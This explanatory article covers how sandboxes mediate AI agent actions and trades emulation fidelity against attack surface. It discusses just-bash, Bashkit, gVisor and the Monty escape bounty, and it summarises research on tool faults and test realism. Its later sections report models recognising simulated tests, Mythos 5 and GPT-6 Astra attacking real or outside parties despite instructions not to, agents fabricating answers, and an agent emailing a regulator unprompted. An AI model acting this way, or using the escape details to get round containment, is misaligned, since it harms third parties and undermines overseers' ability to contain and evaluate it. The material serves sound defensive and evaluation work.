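# Fidelity versus attack surface in sandboxes that mediate AI agent actions

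## What is a sandbox that mediates an agent's actions?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running shell commands or code on a computer. A sandbox is an environment meant to limit what those actions can affect. Sandboxes for agents usually contain a mediator, which interprets, checks, emulates or forwards each action. Operators want the mediator to behave enough like an ordinary computer for the agent to do its work, but also to contain hostile actions. These goals conflict because imitating a computer more closely takes more code, which gives hostile input more to attack.

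An agent can take harmful actions even if nobody built it to be hostile. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for users of its coding agent Claude Code, gives the example of a README file containing unusual instructions, which the model reads and incorporates into its next actions (this is usually called prompt injection). Models also make mistakes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as completely untrusted, like an office worker who may fall for a phishing email, and calls for protection that holds whatever the model outputs.

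In AI work, "sandbox" can also mean a simulator, a digital twin (a virtual copy linked to physical equipment) or a trial under a regulator's supervision (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026, *AI Sandboxes*). The meaning most likely to cause confusion is a tool environment that a language model imitates. The best-known case, according to *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), is ToolEmu, in which GPT-4 reads a tool's specification and makes up the tool's output. No program runs and no file changes, so the agent has nothing to break out of. This setup can show what an agent would try to do, but the results are only as good as the model's imitation. An isolation sandbox, by contrast, runs real code and has to contain its effects.

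### From the model's text to a changed file

For example, a developer might ask an agent on their laptop to find every line marked TODO in a project's source folder and save the list. The model outputs a structured request that names the shell tool and gives the command `grep -r TODO src > notes.txt`. This command searches the folder `src` and all its subfolders for TODO and writes the matching lines to `notes.txt`. The model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. An application around the model takes the command out of the request, runs it and sends the output back as text.

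To run the command, the application passes it to a shell, a program that reads commands and starts other programs. The shell splits the line into words, recognises the `>` sign as a redirect, and starts grep as a new process. A process is a running program with its own memory, which other processes cannot normally read.

Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can access the disk directly. It controls the hardware and keeps processes apart. When a process such as the shell or grep needs something from the kernel, it makes a system call, which is a numbered request with a few arguments. One call might open a file, and others might read or write some bytes. Searching 500 source files takes a few thousand calls, nearly all alike. The kernel checks each call against the user's permissions, does the work and returns an answer. The shell also makes some calls before grep starts, including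 the one that opens `notes.txt`.

When grep ends, the application sends the model an empty reply because the matches went to the file. That reply and the absence of an error are the model's only evidence that the save worked.

The host is the machine, process or network that the sandbox protects. Here it is the laptop, including its kernel, the developer's other files, and the stored passwords and keys. An escape is an effect on the host that the sandbox should have prevented. Creating `notes.txt` in the project is not an escape, because the developer asked for it, but it would be an escape if the same write went to a file that the shell runs at every login.

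### Where a mediator can stand

A command checker sits between the application and the shell and examines the text of each command. It has to parse the shell's language and account for what each program does with its arguments. It protects whatever its rules cover, as long as it interprets the text correctly. Claude Code treats grep as a read-only command that normally needs no approval, but it checks the redirect to `notes.txt` separately, as if the agent had edited that file directly. The sample code in Anthropic's *Bash tool* is cruder and would reject this harmless request. Its allowlist (the only commands it permits) includes grep, but it rejects any command with a free-standing redirect sign. The same page calls the sample "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary".

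An emulated shell or language interpreter replaces the real shell. The April 2026 version of *just-bash*, a program written for agents, reimplements the bash shell's syntax and about 80 commands, including grep. Such a mediator has to implement the language and every option of every command that an agent might use. It protects the host's files because the emulated commands can reach only the file system that the application gives them. In one configuration, reads come from the real disk and writes stay in memory. If the agent writes `notes.txt`, its next command would find the file, but a developer who opens the project folder would not. The file disappears when the sandbox stops, as Vercel's *In-Memory Implementation* explains.

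Further down, inside the host's kernel, a system call filter such as Linux's seccomp checks each request a process makes. It can use only the call's number and raw argument values, not the command behind it. Whoever writes the filter's rules has to know which calls a program legitimately needs, so that the filter can protect the kernel by blocking the others. The open-source project gVisor, which takes a different approach, rates rule-based sandboxing highly where the permitted surface can be small. But it considers a reliable policy extremely hard to write for arbitrary unknown programs, which agents write routinely.

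A seccomp filter also cannot tell `notes.txt` from a password file, because the name is in memory that the filter does not read. Claude Code's optional sandbox uses other kernel features that do handle paths, through bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can by default read almost the whole disk but write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. Containers use similar kernel features. Each container gets its own view of files, processes and network, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel.

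A user-space kernel answers those calls itself. gVisor, the standard example, acts as the kernel for grep but runs as an ordinary program on the host's kernel. It has to reproduce Linux's system calls closely enough that programs written for Linux keep working. It protects the host's kernel by making only a limited set of calls to it.

With a virtual machine monitor, the sandbox contains a complete second kernel, called the guest kernel, running on virtual hardware. The guest kernel handles grep's system calls. The monitor receives lower-level requests, such as writing a block of data at a certain position on a virtual disk, so it has to handle devices but not files or commands. It protects the host's kernel and everything that depends on that kernel. Anthropic warns that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, because their safety depends heavily on the code that emulates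 the devices. Firecracker, a monitor for small virtual machines, leaves out unnecessary devices for that reason.

The last place where a sandbox can mediate an agent's actions is the connection to the network. The TODO search never uses the network, so a network proxy is not involved until the agent tries to send `notes.txt` somewhere. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code have no direct route out and must go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the hostname of each connection against an allowlist. The proxy has to interpret connection protocols, and it protects other machines and any secrets that the agent has read. By default, it does not decrypt traffic and relies on the hostname that the client supplies. An agent can still send data to any site on the allowlist.

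### Judging an action or carrying it out

Some of these mediators, such as command checkers and system call filters, only check whether an action is allowed, and other code carries it out. A proxy is similar, but it also forwards the traffic it allows. An emulated shell or a user-space kernel carries out the action itself. A virtual machine monitor falls in between, since it performs the device operations while the processor runs most of the guest's instructions directly.

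A mediator that only approves or blocks actions can be small, but it must predict what another program will do. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) examined eight coding agents and found that in all of them, a checker parses the command's text and then passes the same text to a real shell, which parses it again. Only the shell's parse determines what the command does. An emulated shell avoids a mismatch between the two parses because the same code interprets the command and carries it out, but the emulator has to contain all of that code.

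The level at which a sandbox judges an action also matters. Lecture slides from UT Austin separate what an agent can touch, which the operating system enforces, from when it must ask a person. Claude Code decides on permission from a command's text before it runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process. The sandbox's limit therefore holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", according to Anthropic. Pirch and colleagues give a reason why low-level enforcement is strong. Almost every attempt to read stored data goes through a single system call, but an agent can write that attempt using grep, sed, cat or its own script. A checker that reads the command's text has to anticipate these variations, whereas the kernel can check the system call. However, a kernel that allows writes to the project folder has no information about their purpose,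 so it cannot distinguish saving the TODO list from overwriting the only copy of a design document.

The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the protection to hold, and it changes with the mediator's position.

| Mediator | What performs the write to `notes.txt` | What must also work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Command checker | The host's kernel, at the real shell's and grep's request | The shell, grep and the host's kernel |
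| Emulated shell | The emulator, in memory or through the host's kernel | The language runtime underneath it and the host's kernel |
| System call filter | The host's kernel | The parts of that kernel that the filter leaves open |
| User-space kernel | The user-space kernel, with a few calls to the host | The parts of the host's kernel that it still uses |
| Virtual machine monitor | The guest kernel, then the monitor's virtual disk | The processor's virtualization features and part of the host's kernel |
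| Network proxy | Not involved | Whatever blocks every other route out |

grep is in the table's first row and in no other. If a checker is the only protection, everything depends on grep doing what the checker expects of it. Once the operating system confines the process, grep can misbehave as much as it likes within its limits.

The attack surface is the code and interfaces outside the agent's control that its input can reach. gVisor's *Security Model* defines it by the interactions a malicious application can have with the rest of the system. An emulated grep that runs in the application's own process is part of the attack surface, and hostile input can reach it through the search pattern and the contents of every file it searches. A real grep inside a virtual machine is not, because an attacker who takes it over gains only a process already inside the sandbox. Andronchik and Lokhmakov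 describe the general case as four layers, from top to bottom: the agent's program, a guest kernel, the mediator, and the host's kernel. An attacker who starts at the top can reach the host's kernel only through the mediator, so they measure the mediator's contact with that kernel.

### The trade-off and the two ways to fail

gVisor's stated aims are to limit how much of the host's kernel an application can reach and still give the application all the features it expects. The second aim is called fidelity, meaning how closely the sandbox's outputs and effects match those of the environment it stands for. gVisor supports a feature only if Linux containers need it, because "there are no bugs in unwritten code" (gVisor, 2019). At that time, it covered 237 system calls and left out features such as video playback and arbitrary device drivers.

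Each feature a mediator reproduces makes the sandbox more useful but also exposes more code to hostile input. *just-bash* disables Python and JavaScript by default because they are "additional security surface". If an agent's task needs Python, the operator must either enable it and accept the larger attack surface or leave the agent without it.

A sandbox that passes actions on to the real system still exposes code to attack. A container gets very high fidelity from very little new code because the real grep runs on the real kernel. But the host's kernel answers grep's calls, and a flaw in it can let the agent's program escape. Moving the mediator changes which code is exposed and how much damage a flaw in that code can do. This can be a large gain, but the trade-off between fidelity and attack surface remains.

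A mediator can fail by letting an attacker take it over. Some input triggers a flaw in its code, and the attacker's instructions then run with the mediator's privileges. The damage depends on where the mediator runs. *just-bash* works without a virtual machine around it, so a takeover could expose whatever the surrounding application can reach, possibly including its keys. An attacker who takes over gVisor still has only limited access to the host's kernel. The remedy is to fix the flaw and put another boundary around the mediator.

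It can also incorrectly predict what an action will do, and so allow a forbidden effect even though its code runs as written and no attacker controls it. In the TODO search, suppose that `src` contains a file of passwords and that a permission rule in Claude Code forbids reading it. Anthropic states that such rules apply to recognised commands that name the file, but not to a recursive search that comes across it. If a line in the password file contains the word TODO, the search copies that line into `notes.txt`, and it enters the model's context when the agent reads its own list. Anthropic's remedy is to switch on the operating system's sandbox, which blocks the path for every process and doesn't have to predict from a command's text which files a search will open.

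## What does fidelity mean, and what fails without it?

A sandbox can match a real computer in some ways but not others, so "high fidelity" means little until someone says which ways. In *Agentic AI Security*, a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) give the examples of an emulator's programming interface, delays and kinds of error. They ask people who test agent security in emulated environments to state their fidelity assumptions. Whether current environments are close enough to the real world is one of the survey's open challenges.

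### Four kinds of fidelity

For an agent that runs commands, output fidelity means a command returns the same text and exit status as it would outside the sandbox. The exit status is a number that indicates whether the program succeeded or failed. Effect fidelity means the command leaves behind the same files, database records and running processes. Coverage is the share of the features an agent uses that the sandbox supports at all. Realism is how genuine the environment looks to the agent, which can judge only from what its tools return.

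A sandbox can have any of these without the others. *just-bash* can run the TODO search correctly and still leave no `notes.txt` on the disk. The gap between output and effect can be much wider when a language model simulates the tools. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on predicting both a tool's reply and the changes it makes to stored data. On calls that change data, GLM-5 gave exactly the right reply 81.7% of the time but the right data only 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem on calls that should have failed and changed nothing. It always left the data alone, but its reply matched only 15% of the time because it tended to omit the structured wrapper around the error message.

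Coverage can be poor even where everything else is exact. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a test environment whose shell tool runs real programs, but only 24 of them, so an agent that needs any other program has to do without it. An environment can also look real when nothing in it runs. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had a language model write every tool result in simulated coding sessions, and on ordinary tasks the models they tested could barely tell the transcripts from real work.

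Singh and colleagues conclude from such gaps that evidence about one aspect of a sandbox can't stand in for evidence about another, and that a claim about real use is only as strong as the weakest evidence it depends on.

### Refusals and wrong answers

When a mediator receives a command it cannot reproduce, it can refuse or return a wrong result. Suppose an emulated grep lacks one of the real program's options. If it stops with the message "unknown option", the agent can write the search another way. If it ignores the option and returns half the matches, the list looks normal and the agent plans its work around it.

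Two experiments suggest that this difference matters a lot, although both used faults that researchers injected into tools, not an emulator's natural errors. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks, for a total of 1,920 trials. In some trials a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a renamed parameter, and in others it returned a wrong value in the right format. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so the wrong values probably don't account for all of the 58.8%.

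Kaynar and colleagues tested how the response to a tool fault affects the answers agents give, keeping the tool and the moment of the fault fixed. After receiving incomplete data, agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% after a plain notice that the data was unavailable. The share of correct answers was 42.0% with incomplete data and 60.5% with the notice. The size of the effect depended on the model. With the notice, the rate of false answers fell from 25% to zero for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

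The same thing happens outside experiments. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) cites a production system in which a stored error page passed for the content the agent had requested, which led to a confident and entirely false analysis.

Telling the agent to be careful does not seem to help much. For one pair of models, Kraishan added an instruction to check every tool result, and detection did not change. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent a value, which reduced false answers overall from 17.3% to 13.7% but did not help when the data was incomplete (38% before, 40% after). They also tried a second, stronger model as a monitor, along with code that compared the agent's figures with the tool outputs. With incomplete data, false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The comparison cannot catch a total calculated from half the rows, because that total matches the rows the agent received.

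The mediator is therefore a better place to prevent silent errors, because its code can detect an option that it does not implement, whereas the agent receives only the result.

Refusals also do harm. In Kraishan's trials, agents that lost a tool ended in the same state as a fault-free run 39.9% of the time, against a baseline of 63.3% between two fault-free runs. Wrong values hardly changed this measure, at 60.4%, but it ignores anything false that the agent tells the user. The harm from a refusal may depend on what the message contains. In *Outcome Monitors*, a warning helped agents only if it listed tools they could use to recover. A sandbox that lacks a feature should probably name the nearest substitute.

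An agent can sometimes repair the problem itself if the sandbox is faithful enough to allow it. Kaynar and colleagues used real file permissions, and in one variant they let agents change the permissions on a blocked file. DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B reached only 4.2%. If this holds more widely, capable agents lose the most when a sandbox leaves out details of the real system.

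### Counting matches, refusals and errors

Suppose a team collects 200 commands from agents' real sessions and runs each one on an ordinary machine and in the sandbox, starting from the same files. It then compares the output, the exit status and the resulting files. In this hypothetical test, 170 commands match exactly, 24 stop in the sandbox with a clear refusal, and 6 finish normally there but with a wrong result.

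The sandbox answered 176 of the 200 commands, so its coverage is 88%. Of those 176 answers, 170 were right, so its accuracy on answered commands is 96.6%. Neither figure is enough by itself, and the overall match rate of 85% (170 of 200) can mislead, as two possible changes to the sandbox show.

| Version of the sandbox | Match | Refused | Wrong | Coverage | Accuracy on answered commands | Overall match |
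|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 170 | 24 | 6 | 88% | 96.6% | 85% |
| Refuses the 6 commands it got wrong | 170 | 30 | 0 | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| Attempts the 24 it refused, half of them correctly | 182 | 0 | 18 | 100% | 91% | 91% |

The version that attempts everything has the best coverage and overall match, but it produces three times as many silent errors as the original. For most agents, the version with 30 refusals would be the better choice.

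Small error rates also add up over a long task, so even a silent error rate of 3% per command is significant. If an agent ran 20 commands like these and each failed independently, it would meet at least one refusal in about 92% of tasks and at least one silent error in about 46%. Real errors are less evenly spread, because an agent that relies on an unsupported option tends to use it repeatedly.

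The comparison is only fair if both systems start from the same state. *MCP-Persona* (2026), which tests agents on simulated personal apps, took 50 recorded interactions with 14 tools from the workplace app Lark, worked out the real system's state before each one, and loaded that state into the simulator. Half of the recordings were of failed interactions. Including failures is sensible because a simulator can easily get the successes right but return generic error messages, and agents need the specific message to recover.

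Two runs of the same command on the same real computer can produce different timestamps or process numbers, so a strict comparison would count harmless variation as error. The team also has to decide whether a missing space in a listing should count as much as deleting the wrong file. The results apply only to the kinds of command in the sample, so a sandbox that does well on file searches may do badly when an agent installs software.

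### When a language model invents the results

ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023) uses a language model to make up replies for any tool that has a written description. A second language model judges whether the agent behaved safely. Human reviewers checked the failures ToolEmu identified and judged that 68.8% could really occur. The remaining three in ten, roughly, were therefore products of the emulation or the automated judging.

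More recently, Liu and colleagues measured how accurately seven models simulate tools. The models had an easier task than ToolEmu's emulator, since each received the current data, the tool call and the tool's source code. The researchers compared the models' predictions with the results of running the code, for 400 calls in 167 environments. The models were almost always right about the data when nothing should change, but many also predicted no change when the data should have changed. Accuracy was between 36% and 72% when there was one change to make, and no model exceeded 4% when there were five.

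Most of these errors would be hard for an agent to notice. When a call involved three or more changes and the predicted data was wrong, four of the seven models still gave exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time. The agent would see a normal confirmation and carry on, even though the simulated world was already in the wrong state.

These figures may somewhat understate what the models can do. Exact matching gives no partial credit, and some values, such as the time of a transaction, cannot be known without running the code. The models also ran without extended reasoning in the main comparison. But a small model that Liu and colleagues trained for this task reached only 45.3% overall, against 42.3% for the best general model, and it too failed on calls with many changes.

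The alternative is to write the simulated tools as ordinary code that keeps track of its own data. *MCP-Persona* does this, and its tools' replies were roughly three times as similar to the real tools' replies as the baseline's were. But *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) notes that reliable, high-fidelity environments usually take substantial manual effort to build, which is why researchers have used them more for evaluation than for training.

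### Training and tests that do not carry over

Developers train agents by rewarding them for success in many practice environments. If a simulated tool confirms an action that would have failed in reality, the agent gets a reward for a mistake. This argument from Liu and colleagues is plausible, but they did not train agents in faulty simulators to measure the damage, so its size is unclear. They also say that performance in other environments needs separate validation.

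Most direct measurements of how fidelity affects safety tests come from robotics. *RT-Safe* (2026) compared a simulator that pauses while the model thinks with one that keeps running, across 288 pairs of models and tasks. Agents completed about as many tasks either way (91.3% with pauses and 94.1% without), but the share they completed safely fell from 19.8% with pauses to 0.7% without. The instructions about timing also differed between the two modes, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a drop.

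*MANIGUARD* (2026) compared simulated and physical robots. Their task success rates had a correlation of 0.91 across twelve comparisons, but the correlation for safety violation rates was only 0.09. A team that checked only task success would have judged the simulator excellent, even though it barely predicted safety violations.

Both results illustrate a problem that applies to command-line sandboxes, although neither provides a figure for them. Developers tend to check the features that ordinary tasks need, but safety can depend on details, such as timing, that those tasks never exercise.

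### Does an artificial-looking environment change behaviour?

Many safety tests now use Petri, a program in which one language model plays the user and the tools while another model, the target, tries to do a task. Petri applies much the same method as ToolEmu to long sessions. If the target notices that the user and tools are simulated, the test may no longer show how it would behave in real use.

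Either the environment or the task can reveal to a model that it is being tested. To separate the two, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute collected real coding sessions from the institute's staff and ran the same tasks through an improved version of Petri. The best model could tell a simulated transcript from a real one 62% of the time, and most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. All the models did better when the simulated task instead offered a chance to sabotage safety research, so making the environment more realistic can't disguise a task that looks like a test.

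Realism also affects what a test finds. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had Petri draft several versions of each simulated action, revise them with feedback from a copy of the target model, and keep the most lifelike. They measured how often the target ranked a test transcript as more realistic than a real one, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5, so even the improved tests were usually recognisable.

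Scores for worrying behaviour went up for three of the four models and down for GPT-5.5. Differences in the scenarios seem to explain this. GPT-5.5 had scored high largely because it took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found wrongdoing and could not reach a person. The more realistic tests rarely created that situation. They put harmful requests inside routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 more often complied. So the study shows that realism changes the results, but it can't isolate the effect of the target's suspicion.

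*ANCHOR* (2026), a test of command-line agents, has similarly ambiguous results. Adding realistic work files and internal applications raised its overall harm score only from 82.1 to 85.9, but nearly doubled its score for how far agents went beyond the user's request, from 29.6 to 55.2. The agents may have taken the situation more seriously, or they may just have had more to act on.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's suspicion that a scenario is not real could bias a test in either direction. The test may exaggerate the danger if the model does things it would otherwise avoid because it believes nothing is real, or understate the danger if the model recognises a test of its values and behaves better than usual.

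There is some evidence that tests understate unsafe behavior. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that covers both chat and robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and *SayDo* finds no systematic influence of such suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model noted that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusal might be correct, guessed that the action was probably the expected response, and took it.

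The concern about exaggeration is strongest for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and checked whether they attacked anyone outside the exercise. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for every other model. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, had already found that the model sometimes cited the simulation to justify its attacks. They think this may have driven some of the attacks but call the effect an open question.

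Better simulation would remove some of these clues. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues gave the simulating model small tools to compute values it had been getting wrong, such as hashes (short fingerprints of a file's contents). But GPT-6 Astra also reported errors that did not exist. It once counted 63 characters in a hash that had the correct 64 and took this as a sign that the hash was fake.

A model can even mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's open-source project while describing the people involved as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the episode with simulated tools and added evidence that the person was real. With 16 such additions, when asked directly, Mythos 5 mostly acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person, but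 it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A more convincing sandbox would not have solved this, so the limits on what an agent can affect have to hold whether or not it believes its surroundings are real.

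## Why does a more complete emulated shell or interpreter have more to attack?

An emulated shell has to enforce such limits in its own code because the kernel applies one set of permissions to the whole process the shell runs in. An emulated grep is a function inside that process, which is often the same application that calls the model. An attacker who takes over the function that handles search patterns therefore gains all of the process's permissions.

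Every imitated feature needs code that processes the agent's input. For grep, the emulator has to parse the options, walk through folders, decode each file and match the pattern. The matcher is itself a small interpreter, and on some matchers a short pattern can take exponentially long. Supporting awk, a text-processing tool with its own programming language, adds another parser and more loops that may never end. Antivirus programs that emulate suspicious files ran into the same problem earlier.

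Features that are safe separately can be unsafe together. An emulator with 80 commands has 3,160 possible pairs. Most pairs never interact, but a command that renames files or runs other commands can let input bypass a check that otherwise works.

### What each option in just-bash exposes

The operator of *just-bash* chooses how much of a computer it imitates. By default, all files are in memory and the agent's commands cannot touch the disk. Hostile input can still reach the shell's parser, the imitated commands and the JavaScript engine that runs them. (*just-bash* is written in TypeScript, which runs as JavaScript.)

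JavaScript prevents most of the memory errors that are common in C, but its inheritance system creates another risk. Most JavaScript objects inherit methods from a shared parent object, called a prototype, so code that changes a prototype affects every object that inherits from it, including the application's. Code that follows inheritance links from a carelessly made object may also reach functions outside the sandbox. The developers say they designed *just-bash* to resist such attacks, but they describe it as beta software and acknowledge that running without a virtual machine adds risk.

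Even reading a file held in memory can run code on the host. The application may supply a function in place of a file's contents, and *just-bash* calls that function when the agent first reads the file. If the function downloads something, the agent's read causes the application to make a network request, even when the sandbox's own network access is off.

The overlay option, which reads from a real folder but keeps changes in memory, lets the agent work on an existing project. But it also lets the agent read any passwords in that folder, and the emulator needs code that keeps every path inside the folder. The read-write option also saves changes to disk. The developers advise keeping the writable folder separate from the installed *just-bash* package and other trusted code. Otherwise, the agent could escape without exploiting any flaw in the emulator, by editing a file that the application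 later runs.

In *just-bash*, network access is off by default, and the command curl, which fetches web pages, does not exist until the operator enables network access. The operator then lists the permitted addresses. Each request must match the protocol, host and port of a listed address exactly, and its path must start with the listed path. By default, *just-bash* allows only requests that read data. It also checks redirects, because a permitted site could otherwise forward the request to a forbidden one.

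The application can add a secret key to outgoing requests without exposing it to the agent or the agent's commands. An attacker who took over the emulator could still get the key, because it is in the same process as the emulator.

The JavaScript and Python options each add an entire language. *just-bash* runs both as WebAssembly, a format for programs that have their own block of memory and can call only the functions the host gives them. A memory error in the Python interpreter should therefore damage only that block. But scripts are of little use if they can't open files, so the host has to supply functions for that. The JavaScript option imitates parts of the Node.js library, including functions for files, subprocesses and network requests (Node.js is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser). It limits scripts to 64 MB of memory and 10 seconds by default, or 60 seconds with network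 access.

The developers leave both languages off for security, but they include the database program SQLite without a similar switch. SQLite also runs as WebAssembly and accepts a whole query language, although it does less than Python. Which programs to leave off is a matter of judgement, and the choice is different in Bashkit, another emulator.

### What Bashkit leaves out and what it limits

Bashkit is an emulated bash shell written in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. Its *Threat Model* treats every script as potentially malicious and lists possible attacks and the defence against each.

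Some defences work by leaving out a feature. Bashkit, for example, lets scripts create symbolic links, which are files that point to another path, but does not follow them. If it did, a harmless-looking name in the agent's workspace could lead to a password file elsewhere. As a result, projects that rely on links will not work as they do on Linux.

Scripts in Bashkit also cannot start real processes, run jobs in the background or switch to an administrator's account. These limits remove a large class of escapes, but they also prevent an agent from running an ordinary compiler or starting a test server. Bashkit has no `/proc`, the Linux directory that shows information about running processes, which can include environment variables where applications often keep their keys.

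Bashkit omits commands that look up internet addresses because an agent could hide a secret in the name it looks up. For the same reason, operators cannot permit all subdomains of a site at once.

Other commands return invented values. `hostname` and `whoami` return whatever the operator has configured, and the shell reports its process number as 1. Bashkit used to take some realistic values from the host instead. The shell returned the host process's real number, and Bashkit's version of the data tool jq could read the host's environment variables. The developers have fixed both.

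Each feature that remains needs limits. The table gives defaults and values from the documentation's sample configuration.

| Feature | What a hostile script could do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Submit huge or deeply nested scripts | 10 MB of input, 100 levels and 100,000 parsing steps |
| Commands and loops | Run forever | 10,000 commands, 10,000 passes per loop and 30 seconds |
| Functions | Call themselves endlessly | 100 calls deep |
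| Files | Fill the host's memory | 10 MB per file, 100 MB in total and 10,000 files |
| Comparing two files | Force an enormous comparison table | 10 million cells |
| Web requests | Download without end or hang | 10 MB per response, 10 seconds to connect and 30 seconds to read |
| Python | Exhaust memory or time | 64 MB, 1 million allocations, 200 levels of recursion and 30 seconds |

An operating system can impose many of these limits on a separate process, but an emulator inside the application has to implement them and apply them on every code path. In Bashkit, two commands that run further script text once did so without applying the parser's limits. The overlay file system accounts for seven entries in the threat list, including changes to file permissions that bypassed the storage limit. Bashkit has fixed these, but it lists its protection against endless awk loops and slow search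 patterns as only partial.

Some of Bashkit's remaining errors affect both fidelity and security. Several commands confuse characters with bytes, and some of them crash on text with accented letters, which take up more than one byte each. Bashkit catches these crashes, but one command can lose data without warning, which is the kind of error agents often miss. The same confusion can make Bashkit misjudge where a permitted web path ends, so the developers advise using only ASCII characters in the allowlist.

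The threat list also shows how much work an additional language or tool adds, with 20 entries for Python, 13 for SQLite and 14 for the version-control program git. These counts depend partly on how carefully the developers looked for threats, and some entries only record that a dangerous function is missing. Still, most entries would be unnecessary without the language or tool they cover.

Bashkit is stricter than *just-bash* about SQLite. It keeps SQLite off until the developer includes it in the build, registers the command and sets an environment variable. Exploratory tests had found that some forbidden database settings got past the blocklist when written in a different form, and that databases could exceed the operator's size limit.

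### A simple model of the risk

Suppose an emulator consists of many small pieces of code, each with a small and independent chance of containing an exploitable flaw. If λ is the expected number of flaws, the chance of having none is about e^(−λ). The chance of at least one is therefore:

P(at least one flaw) = 1 − e^(−λ)

If the expected number of flaws in the shell and its text commands is 0.2, the chance of at least one is about 18%. If Python and JavaScript add 0.2 each, the total is 0.6 and the chance rises to about 45%. These values are illustrative, since nobody knows the expected number of flaws in a real emulator.

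The curve flattens as λ grows. With three expected flaws, the chance of at least one is 95%, and removing a third of them lowers it only to 86%. Leaving out features therefore helps most when the remaining code has few flaws, because in a badly flawed emulator an attacker who loses one way in will probably find another.

Estimating λ from the number of lines of code can be very misleading. Suppose a shell has 10,000 lines, all within the agent's reach, and one exploitable flaw for every 50,000 lines, which gives the λ of 0.2 used above. Now add a well-tested library of 100,000 lines, of which the agent can reach a tenth, with one flaw for every 200,000 lines. The library adds only 0.05 to λ, so the chance of at least one flaw rises from 18% to 22%, although the program is now eleven times as long.

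Risk also depends on privilege, which the formula ignores. A flaw in a Python interpreter that runs as WebAssembly may give an attacker only that interpreter's memory, whereas the same flaw in the application's own code could give the attacker everything the application has. A few lines of code can also carry far more risk than the rest. For Monty, a Python interpreter written for AI agents, Pydantic's security page calls for the most careful review of the code that manages memory for Python objects and the code that gives scripts access to real folders.

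### Monty's bounty rounds

Monty, which the software company Pydantic develops in Rust, runs a subset of Python without using CPython, the standard interpreter, or any other C code. According to the documentation for its core component, *monty*, a script can reach files, environment variables and the network only through functions and folders that the application provides. When a script calls one of these functions, Monty pauses while the application does the work, then continues with the result.

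Monty at first supported only a small subset of Python. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook describes a version without `open()`, which opens files, or `eval()` and `exec()`, which run text as code. Willison (2026), in *pydantic-monty investigation*, had a coding agent examine the May release, which still left out much of CPython and generally gave a clear error when code used an unsupported feature. Monty now has all three functions, though `open()` works only on files that the application makes available.

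In April 2026, Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could read a secret file or environment variable on a public server. Only the Monty interpreter protected the server, so the contest tested the interpreter alone (Colvin, 2026, *Hack Monty*). The server received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses. Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs obtained the environment variable in less than 48 hours.

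*Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026), a postmortem of the contest, traces the breach to two flaws that were dangerous only in combination. One was in the garbage collector, the part of the interpreter that frees unused memory. Python normally frees an object when nothing refers to it, but two lists that contain each other would never be freed this way. To free such groups, the collector starts from a set of objects known to be in use, follows their references and frees everything it doesn't reach. Monty's starting set was incomplete, so the collector could free an object that a running operation still needed.

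The other flaw was in a section of "unsafe" Rust, where the programmer, not the compiler, must ensure that memory is used correctly. Monty's developers had chosen unsafe Rust because the safe alternatives made the code slower and more complicated. This section relied on the collector never removing an object that was in use. Attackers could make the collector remove such an object and put their own data in its place, which let them run their own code in the Monty process. According to Hewitt, the collector's flaw would probably have caused only a crash or wrong results in safe Rust.

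Both flaws were in code that exists because Monty imitates Python. Ordinary Python programs can create lists that contain each other, and they can read one object while changing another. Monty has to support both, which Rust's usual rules make awkward. A much simpler language for agents could have avoided the problem, but models would have had to learn it, and existing Python code would not have run.

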